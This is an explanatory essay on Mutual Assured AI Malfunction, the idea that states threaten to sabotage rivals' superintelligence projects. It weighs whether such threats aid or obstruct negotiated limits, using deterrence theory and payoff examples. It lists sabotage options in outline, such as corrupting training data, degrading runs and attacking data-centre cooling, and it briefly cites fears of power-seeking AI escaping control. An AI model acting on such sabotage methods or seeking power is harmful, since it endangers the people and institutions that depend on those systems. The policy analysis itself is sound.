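# Do threats to sabotage AI projects help or hinder negotiated limits on AI?

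## What sabotage is being threatened, and what limits might be negotiated?

Since 2025 several American strategists have argued that rival states should threaten to sabotage each other's projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also argue that states will probably make such threats whether or not anyone recommends it. The sabotage could range from a covert cyber operation to a physical attack on a data centre. The United States and China have the most at stake. Some of these strategists hope the threats will lead to negotiated limits, which are formal or informal agreements between rival states to restrict AI development. Their critics expect a government under threat to hide its work and distrust any deal. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so both sides base their arguments largely on older rivalries, above all the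 nuclear one.

### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

The simplest fear is that one state could use AI to dominate its rivals. Companies already use AI to help build better AI. If that work became fully automatic, each generation of systems could design the next at machine speed, and a lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion" and expect a state that completed one to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts think such an AI could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a defence that no missile could get through.

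Winning the AI race might bring what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define this as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. They are far from sure it is possible, since the winner would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. But a government that fears for its survival may act on even a modest probability that a rival could gain such an advantage.

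The other fear is that a superintelligence might escape its makers' control and pursue goals that nobody chose, harming every country, including its makers' own. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This fear calls for a different remedy, because an American promise never to use superintelligence against China might ease Chinese fears of domination, if Beijing believed it, but would not prevent an accident in California. But a government that takes loss of control seriously has a reason to slow its own laboratories, which gives rivals something to discuss besides who will win the race.

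### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds a strategy on these fears. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and because every state can foresee this, none would make the bid.

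They present MAIM first as a description and then as advice, arguing that the leading AI powers already live under it because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and companies racing their rivals don't have time to fix any of this. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on such places or prepare attacks on them.

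The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but the comparison can mislead. Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation, while under MAIM the rival acts before the dangerous capability exists. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 post, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that sabotage lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it needs neither, since the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody would learn who was responsible. They prefer to compare MAIM to the American effort to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

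Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks by how far they escalate a conflict. The mildest is espionage, by which agencies learn what a rival is training and where. Next comes covert disruption, in which an insider or a hacker corrupts the data or quietly degrades a training run, so that the finished system performs poorly and its makers may not know why. Open cyberattacks follow, for instance on a data centre's power supply or cooling. Then come physical strikes on data centres, which were at issue in a 2026 dispute over Chinese sites, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

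It is uncertain how much of this ladder a state could use. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine Washington or Beijing going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, though either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that projects may become so well protected against hackers and insiders that missiles are the only option left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable.

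Hendrycks and Khoja accept that rivals with poor information about each other may attack too early or by mistake, though they attribute this risk to the AI race rather than to their proposal. To reduce it, they propose that governments tell each other which activities they would disrupt, with fully automated AI research first on the list, and how they would escalate. Governments would also avoid fortifying AI sites in ways that look like preparation to race ahead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that data centres should be built away from cities, so that an attack on one is less likely to grow into a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose inspections, and switches that would let rivals jointly shut a project down. These measures begin to resemble arms control. Hendrycks and Khoja say the standoff has to last only some years, until states can move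 to an arrangement they can verify.

### Deterrence, compellence, assurance and verification

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from starting something. Washington might warn Beijing, for example, that it will disable any data centre where AI systems begin to design their successors without human researchers. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone stop or reverse what they are already doing. Beijing might demand that an American laboratory abandon a training run now in its third month, and interfere with the run until the laboratory gives in.

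Both kinds need an assurance, which is a stated or implied promise that the threatener will hold back if the target complies. In the Chinese example, the interference has to end when the run ends, and the laboratory has to believe that Beijing will not demand its chips the following month. Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. For example, an inspector might visit a data centre and confirm that the number of chips there matches the number declared.

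Much of what people call AI deterrence is closer to compellence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely because the target complies by doing nothing, and each day without an attack makes it a little more believable that compliance will keep the target safe. Once a project is under way, the target has to change course to comply. By Schelling's reasoning, the threatener must then set a deadline, may have to start hurting the target before anyone believes the threat, and must say how far the target has to pull back. Schelling thought this last problem was easier when the activity is discrete and well defined, since the threatener can simply demand that it stop. Using "too much computing power" is clearly not such an activity. Fully automated AI research might be, if anyone could say when research had become fully automated. Rendall and colleagues already see arguable early stages of it in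 the coding agents on which AI engineering now relies.

The same threat can be deterrence in one direction and compellence in the other. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion, and the companies whose chiefs they quote are American. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If both are right, an American threat would have to deter China from starting, while a Chinese threat would have to compel the United States to reverse course, which is much harder.

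It is also hard to assure the target that it will be better off if it complies. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, observed that a state loses essentially as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. Such a state may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would at least have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. That is a fair reply about speed, but the target would still have little to gain by complying.

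A bigger threat does not make up for a weak assurance either. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to *The Art of Coercion* (2025), the political scientist Reid Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a coercer takes to make its threat believable make its promise of restraint less believable. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, likewise hold that the credibility of an assurance depends on power and on a reputation for restraint. A state able to disable any data centre will easily make its threat believable but will have trouble persuading anyone that it would stop.

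### What rivals might agree to

Proposals for negotiated limits on AI range from a telephone hotline to a worldwide halt. Under each, a rival would have to disclose something, trust the other side to respect its compliance, and win domestic approval.

| Possible limit | What a rival must disclose | What it must trust | Whose consent it needs at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caps on computing power | Where its advanced chips are, and how many | That the other side will not use the list for targeting, or demand a lower cap next year | Companies and investors who have paid for the chips |
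| Ban on fully automated AI research | How much of the work inside its laboratories AI does unaided | That no rival is automating in secret while it abstains | Laboratories whose plans depend on automation |
| Inspections | Access to sites and records | That inspectors will not steal secrets or prepare sabotage | Security agencies, and perhaps legislators |
| Incident channels | Its own accidents and near misses | That the other side will not exploit an admission | Mainly leaders and their officials |

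Incident channels would require the least of states. Pauly (2025), in *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, argues that hotlines and advance notice of missile tests serve both sides and need not involve compellence. Caps on AI can require much more. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reason from "breakout time", the time a state would need to secretly exceed a permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to notice and respond within that time. States could lengthen it by dismantling data centres, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete AI systems capable of automating research, though copies of those systems would be much easier to hide than warships.

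Sabotage and negotiated limits conflict over disclosure, because the list of sites that inspectors want would also help saboteurs. Barnett and Scher find the same tension in laboratory security, which would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but weak enough for a rival state to observe the work and, if necessary, sabotage it.

AI may change the parties to an agreement, which makes it harder for them to trust each other. Patell and Guest note that a penalty for cheating that looks large today could look trivial to a state that had since gained overwhelming power, and that the people in charge by then may want different things. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

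An agreement can itself contain a threat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from MIRI, provides for "Protective Actions" against a state that tries to build superintelligence, with narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. These actions would enforce a rule that states had already negotiated, whereas under MAIM states make the threat first and may or may not negotiate a rule later.

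### Three comparisons

People who argue about MAIM often conflate three questions, one of which is whether threats do better than no threats. In the tallies in Pauly's book, American threats succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. These low rates don't show whether the threats helped, because they don't reveal how often the same targets would have given way unprompted, or whether governments saved their threats for the most stubborn ones. With AI, the baseline itself is disputed. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that the danger of sabotage already exists, governments can choose only between a threat with declared rules and an unspoken one.

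Threats could easily work better than doing nothing but worse than reassurance. Pauly sums up reassurance as "I mean you no harm", whereas the assurance in a threat is "if you comply, I will not harm you". A state that wanted to reassure others might renounce attacks on foreign AI projects, or accept checks on how it would use its own.

The last comparison is between a threat combined with an offer and either one alone. An offer here means a benefit beyond not being punished. Pauly reports that scholars generally find such offers improve the prospects of diplomacy. He cites the American proposal of August 2013 to let Iran keep limited uranium enrichment, which helped speed up the back-channel talks behind the 2015 nuclear deal. Barnett and Scher suggest that a share in the benefits of AI, or a credible pledge of non-aggression, might help states move from mutual sabotage to a verified agreement.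 If a threat and an offer succeeded together, that would be only weak evidence that either works alone.

### Two opposing answers

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats of sabotage help negotiated limits. In their view, the race for superintelligence creates the danger, and powerful states will prepare to sabotage one another whatever anyone advises. Clear warnings and agreed steps of escalation make a panicked attack less likely. They also argue that governments will not rush to admit inspectors without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage gives them one. Because an enforceable agreement would require the same means of detecting and disabling a forbidden project, they call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation".

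Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, that threats of sabotage hinder negotiated limits on AI. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and unevenly, so there will be no obvious moment to strike. Each side would be almost paranoid about the other. Mazarr endorses a summary, drafted by ChatGPT, according to which threats of disruption encourage secrecy, arms racing and instability in a crisis. He argues that the two countries should instead formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and make themselves hard to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also make resilience central in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Other critics object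 that threats confirm a rival's suspicions and strengthen officials there who never wanted a deal.

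## When do threats calm a rivalry, and when do they inflame it?

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state that fears sabotage to slow down and negotiate, while Mazarr expects it to arm and hide. Western strategists debated much the same question about the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In the 1970s, the American political scientist Robert Jervis supplied most of the terms for that debate, and later scholars worked out fairly precisely which facts about the two rivals would settle it.

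### The security dilemma

States can come into conflict even when they want nothing from each other. Jervis (1978) begins *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doubts that his neighbour will stay has a reason to chase the rabbit himself. If he voices that doubt, his neighbour has more reason to doubt him.

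States are worse off than the hunters, because their leaders cannot bind their successors and because many of the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. This second problem is called the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states often lack such purely defensive options. Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary warned that if it ever became superior, the German army could conquer Britain. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet was a weapon against Britain but the British overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

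Jervis argues that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single surprise could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Superintelligence looks bad by this standard because many strategists describe coming second as fatal. Americans argued about the hydrogen bomb in similar terms. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain".

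*Against racing to AGI* uses payoff tables to show how much depends on such beliefs. People who favour racing assume that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. With those numbers, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the paper, lower the payoffs for racing to 3 alone and 1 together, because it could cause accidents or war and might not bring lasting dominance. They raise mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation and leave being left behind at 0. The game is then a stag hunt, in which a government races only because it expects its rival to race. They warn readers to trust the order of the numbers and not their size.

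Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memorandum compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither did.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis described two ways a government can cause the conflict it is trying to prevent. In the spiral model, threats frighten a state that mainly wants safety and make it more hostile. In the deterrence model, concessions encourage a state that wants to expand, and firm threats restrain it.

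Threats can inflame a rivalry even when both governments want only their own safety. Suppose Washington warns that it will disable any Chinese data centre that begins fully automated AI research. Officials in Beijing, who believe they have no plan to dominate anyone, infer that the United States wants to keep China permanently behind. They move equipment to protected sites and prepare cyberattacks on American power supplies. Washington now sees a country that is hiding its AI work and getting ready to attack, as it had suspected. It decides that the first warning was too mild and issues a harsher one.

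MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes from 2017, gives several reasons why governments fail to recognise a spiral while they are in one. Policymakers tend to think that circumstances forced them to act aggressively and to assume that the other side knows this, so they mistake its anger for unprovoked malice. Schoolbooks that leave out a nation's past injuries to its neighbours have a similar effect. Some leaders also believe that states usually give in to threats, although threats tend to provoke a backlash.

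Other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat "tragic" spirals, which stem from security competition, as a separate kind. Better communication may clear up a misunderstanding, but it helps much less if two governments understand each other well and still can't safely trust each other. A race for a decisive weapon could easily be a tragic spiral.

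Covert sabotage would also create confusion about what a rival has done. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict: uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, about what it has done, and about what it believes. A training run that fails by itself might look like an attack, and its owners might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

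In the deterrence model, by contrast, concessions can lead to war. A government makes a concession to an expansionist rival, expecting better behaviour in return, but the rival concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival doesn't believe it, goes too far and triggers a war that an early, firm threat might have prevented.

According to notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor, because it is testing for weakness and will see any concession as a sign of it. Conceding is also riskier when the other state is strong, since it will probably credit its own threats for the concession, and when the thing conceded helps it take more later. Conceding an AI lead that compounds would be an extreme case of the latter. But the notes also describe states that are aggressive without knowing it, with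 Wilhelmine Germany as the model. Standing firm against such a state may be more dangerous than appeasing it.

Charles Glaser refined the two models in *World Politics* in 1992 by separating greed, meaning a wish to expand even when safe, from insecurity. The spiral model describes a state that is insecure but not greedy, while the deterrence model describes one that is greedy but secure. States that are both greedy and insecure are the hardest to handle, because a threat that restrains their ambition also increases their fear. Military preparations can frighten an insecure state by weakening its defences and by making the other side's motives look more hostile. The ability to disable a rival's data centres on command would frighten it in both ways.

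### How much a threat reveals

A rational target can respond to a threat by asking how often a state that only wants to defend itself would make the same threat, rather than assuming the worst. Suppose the target initially sees a 40 percent chance that the threatener seeks domination, and believes that a state seeking domination would make the threat 90 percent of the time.

Suppose 40 of 100 possible threateners are domineering and 60 are defensive, and 36 of the domineering ones make the threat. If defensive states threaten 60 percent of the time, 36 of them make it too. Half of those who threaten are then domineering, so the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener is domineering rises from 40 to 50 percent. If defensive states threaten only 20 percent of the time, 12 of them make the threat. Then 36 of the 48 who threaten are domineering, and the estimate rises to 75 percent.

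| How often a defensive state would threaten | Estimate of domineering intent after a threat | Estimate if no threat comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 50% | 14% |
| 20% of the time | 75% | 8% |

A threat is more damning, then, the less a defensive state would need it.

Whether a threat starts a race can depend on how likely the target then thinks it is that its rival is domineering. Under the final payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*, which are only illustrative, a government does better by holding back as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will hold back too. If it expects a defensive rival to hold back and a domineering one to race, it should still hold back when it sees a 50 percent chance that its rival is domineering, though with less confidence than before the threat. At 75 percent, it should race.

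Two governments may also disagree about which row of the table applies to them. The government making the threat is certain that its fears are reasonable, so it assumes most responsible states would issue the same warning. The target is certain it is innocent and can't see why a defensive state would issue one. Washington could therefore expect to alarm Beijing only mildly and instead raise Beijing's estimate to 75 percent. If Washington then repeated the warning and Beijing treated the repetition as new evidence, the estimate would rise to 93 percent.

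The wording of a threat affects whether it looks defensive. A threat against fully automated AI research has a plausible defensive purpose because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, even a country's allies would be gravely concerned about research that might escape human control. A threat against any large Chinese data centre would come mostly from a state that wanted to stay ahead. This favours narrow red lines, meaning declared limits that a rival must not cross. Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless defend some ambiguity, arguing that the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Ambiguity may well make a rival more cautious, but it also lets a suspicious rival assume the threat is broad.

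### Escaping the spiral with costly signals

Restraint looks very reassuring in the table only because the example assumes that a domineering state would hold back just one time in ten. Restraint that requires little sacrifice is easy to imitate, so a cunning domineering state might hold back half the time to lull its rival. In the second row, the absence of a threat would then lower the target's estimate to 29 percent instead of 8.

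Andrew Kydd, who turned the spiral model into a formal game, argued that rational states can sometimes escape the spiral through costly signals, which are steps that a defensive state can accept but a state bent on domination would find too damaging to fake. His main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who won the trust of American leaders with actions such as the Soviet withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. It is hard to find a step that is costly enough to convince a rival but not too dangerous to take. Theorists known as offensive realists doubt that states can rely on such signals at all, because states have to assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for it. However, mistakes in the laboratory had much milder consequences than a government's misjudgment of a superintelligent rival would have.

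States may rarely be able to reassure their rivals safely. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if defensive weapons are distinguishable from offensive ones and neither has the advantage. If defence has a large advantage, for instance, every state buys defensive weapons whatever its intentions, so only a large concession can reveal benign intentions. AI seems to fail the first condition. A system that finds software flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit, and a foreign observer of the data centre would have trouble telling which it was doing.

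Rendall and colleagues suggest a gentler first step, in which states share research on keeping AI under human control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state gives up little by sharing such research. By Kydd's reasoning, this makes sharing a weak signal, because a domineering state would have the same reason to share, but the research could still prevent an accident.

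The formal no-attack promises that Mazarr recommends are also easy to fake, and he concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He also proposes that the United States show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities, so that others don't expect it to subjugate them. Restraint would be more persuasive than promises, because a state that wanted domination would have to give up real advantages to fake it.

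### The critics of sabotage threats

Mazarr had already criticized MAIM in 2025 with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. Their commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, calls threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". It warns that mutual suspicion could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr quotes. Mazarr adds that a threatened state has a reason to hurry, since it might be able to block the attack if it reached superintelligence first. The state's countermeasure would then be to speed up, which the threat was supposed to prevent.

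Resilience is the critics' main alternative. Mazarr wants the United States to defend, disperse and duplicate its AI facilities, and to prepare society as a whole to withstand disruption. Frelinger and Mueller would also develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however quickly AI advances. Jervis's theory partly supports them. A country that could absorb a surprise would have less to fear from being cheated, so it could risk trusting others and would not need to attack at the first bad sign. But Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. It might make negotiated limits safer to sign without giving any country a new reason to sign them.

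Jervis also warned that a state that becomes invulnerable by growing stronger than everyone else has a secure base from which to exploit them, and that its neighbours will arm in response. Mazarr wants the United States to stay at least level in AI while hiding and hardening its facilities. This is meant to be calming, but Beijing could see it as a threat.

The sharpest disagreement is over how to interpret a rival that protects its AI sites. Mazarr argues that protection reduces the temptation to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its project, dismisses demands for transparency and carries on despite milder sabotage, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerence and can consider "sober next steps". This closely resembles the last stage of a spiral. A state preparing to dominate the world would behave that way, but so might a frightened state, which would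 be unlikely to open its data centres to the people who had been sabotaging them. The behaviour is therefore weak evidence of which kind of state the rival is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less hostile to MAIM than the RAND critics. They think sabotage threats could buy time to make AI safer and to negotiate, or could create so much hostility that most cooperation became impossible, and they do not know which is more likely. They also observe in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if each government thinks its rival regards frontier AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to domination, and would therefore attack. A Chinese leader who considered superintelligence an American fantasy would doubt the official reason for an American threat and would probably look for a more hostile motive.

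### Does the race create the hostility first?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the RAND critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They argue that the hostility begins before any threat, with the bid for total dominance through superintelligence. They see that bid as unilateral and coercive, and would even allow that it could count as an act of war. A state that threatens to stop it is, in their view, only trying to preserve some balance of power.

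*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lays out the same logic in steps. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built a superintelligence, so it would sabotage the American project, and Washington would back down rather than risk a third world war. Each step depends on the one before, and the last is very uncertain. But the first is plausible whether or not anyone has endorsed MAIM. Rendall and colleagues agree that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They add that this might not happen with AI, because leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction.

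The reply is persuasive when the target is racing. A government that openly seeks a decisive lead should expect defensive states to threaten it, so it will learn little about their motives from a threat. If the target is not racing, the other states have no bid for dominance to defend against, and the threat looks much more like aggression. Earlier hostility does not cancel the effect of a new threat. If the race had already raised the target's estimate of domineering intent to 60 percent, a threat would still raise it to 69 percent on the first row's assumption and 87 percent on the second's.

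### Which model fits Washington and Beijing?

Much therefore depends on whether China is racing to superintelligence, and the public evidence suggests that it is not, or not yet. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing modest sums in the most advanced AI, researchers were moving between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models for anyone to run. They thought all this unlikely in a real race. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it.

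According to most of the reports Mazarr has seen, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. They do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

This evidence is limited because a secret project would leave few public traces. Opinion in China may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report with a headline describing China as "starting to talk about AI superintelligence".

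The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, interprets China's position through the deterrence model. It argues that China knows it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. The institute compares this to how Germany treated the Versailles settlement and how the Soviet Union treated nuclear arms control. The warning is reasonable and a good argument for strict verification. But a country that is behind and frightened would also want everyone else to slow down, so China's interest in limits cannot show which model is right.

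American intentions are easier to document. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that can match humans across the board, and the Trump administration has said it seeks "global AI dominance". The administration's actions have been less consistent, since it has also loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Still, an official in Beijing who read the declarations could conclude, with some justification, that the United States is the expansionist power in the deterrence model and that only firmness will restrain it.

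Most American officials would disagree with that description. If they see an American lead as protection against an authoritarian rival, they will take a Chinese threat as proof that they need the lead. This is the Wilhelmine problem from the MIT notes, where the target has large aims but considers them defensive. So a Chinese threat would currently be better justified than an American one, but it might provoke just as much anger.

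For an American threat against China, the spiral model fits the current evidence better. China does not appear to be making the dash that the threat would forbid, so Beijing would have little to give up and a strong reason to suspect another motive. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could provoke China into racing. Clear signs of a large, secret Chinese effort to automate AI research would change this assessment, because a defensive United States would then need to make threats. Even so, China could be both greedy and insecure in Glaser's sense, with ambitions over Taiwan and fears about American AI. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a threat meant only to slow China's AI could reach Beijing during a crisis over the island.

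## How could a credible threat bring a rival to the table?

A threat may frighten a rival, as the spiral model predicts, and still lead it to negotiate. A government deciding whether to negotiate compares a deal with continuing without one, and a threat can make continuing much less attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja base their case for threats of sabotage on this comparison.

### Making a race worth less than a deal

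A government that expects sabotage has to pay for protection and allow for the chance that its project will fail anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja would aim the threats mainly at fully automated AI research, which would give even a government determined to build superintelligence a reason to choose safer methods. If each side can sabotage the other, both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race instead speeds both sides up.

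Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild disruption to make the limits clear where talks have failed to. A government whose training runs keep failing could learn, while there is still time to talk, what its rival will not tolerate. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that sabotage deters even if nobody finds out who was responsible. Anonymous sabotage can make racing unattractive, but a government can't negotiate with an unknown saboteur, and it may not even realise it was attacked.

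Hendrycks and Khoja also expect this pressure to give governments a strong enough reason to admit inspectors. A government under threat could gain by showing that its data centres are not doing the forbidden work, because a rival that can check has less reason to attack on suspicion. They add that wary states probably wouldn't accept a voluntary halt unless someone could detect and stop cheating.

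Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing is worth 50 to the target and a deal is worth 40, so without a threat it races. A rival then threatens sabotage. The target spends 5 on hardening its data centres but still sees a 50 percent chance that an attack would destroy the project. Racing is now worth half of 50, minus 5, which is 20. The deal is still worth 40, so the target should negotiate, even though the threat hasn't improved the deal or persuaded anyone that superintelligence is dangerous.

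### One estimate of the odds

Oscar Delaney, who set out the three premises of MAIM's logic for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also estimated the probability of each. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. If so, he gives about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months, and if they did, about a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The chance that all three premises hold is therefore roughly 25 percent.

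These are Delaney's personal estimates, and modest disagreements change the answer a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each raises the result from 25 percent to 39, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15. The result is the chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by six months or more, which could happen without any agreement. Delaney thinks whether such a standoff lasted would depend on verification, since a government that can't tell whether its rival is complying will be tempted to cheat first.

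The last premise depends partly on what China offers. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. But if China were frightened enough to attack, it should also be willing to slow its own work, and Washington would find a mutual slowdown easier to accept. An American president could present it as a response to American safety worries.

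### Would the target believe the threat?

Wildeford and Delaney object in their joint critique that the target can deter the sabotage. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to a risk of nuclear war, and American officials who expected this would ignore China's threat of sabotage. Delaney also notes that Washington has seen many Chinese "final warnings" come to little.

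The usual reply is that China could start small and escalate gradually, which would show it was serious and leave time to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Both points are somewhat persuasive, but only for a state that already believes its survival is at stake.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project, because developers monitor training closely and can go back to the last good copy of a system. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. In AI war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed them down, though Abecassis says the sample is small and informal.

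If a successful attack left the project worth 30 rather than nothing, racing in the example would be worth 35, and the deal would be only slightly better. A threatener that wanted a bigger margin might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja are content with a smaller margin, since the cost of protection alone would slow a rival down.

The critics also doubt that anyone could clearly define what would trigger an attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Abecassis adds that fully automated research would be a very late trigger, since superintelligence might follow too quickly for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the gap between the two at months to years, and that governments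 could agree on earlier triggers if it proved shorter.

A government threatened over AI can't offer to give something up until it knows what it would have to give up. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would not work. Delaney defends vagueness with the example of NATO, which has never said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before someone shot it down. Russia is still probably more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. But Russian pilots, unlike a government facing a vague threat over AI, know they can comply by staying out of NATO airspace.

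Another objection is that the argument for inspections is circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents the threat of sabotage as leverage for demanding inspections, but Abecassis points out that the state making the threat may need inspections to know whether a rival has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can start with the spying they already do and add formal verification later. That could work for large, visible projects, and would work best with the earlier lines that Abecassis prefers, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres, though these would also delay some of AI's benefits.

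### Proving a secret capability can ruin it

Cyberattacks would be less risky for a state to threaten than missile strikes, but much harder to threaten convincingly. Suppose a Chinese agency has found a way into the cooling system of an American data centre. If it keeps the details secret, American officials may think it is bluffing, but if it proves its access by switching the cooling off for ten minutes, engineers will look for the flaw and fix it. In the earlier example, a target that saw only a 10 percent chance of losing its project would value racing at 40, the same as the deal, so a threat the target doubts may have no bargaining value even when the capability is real.

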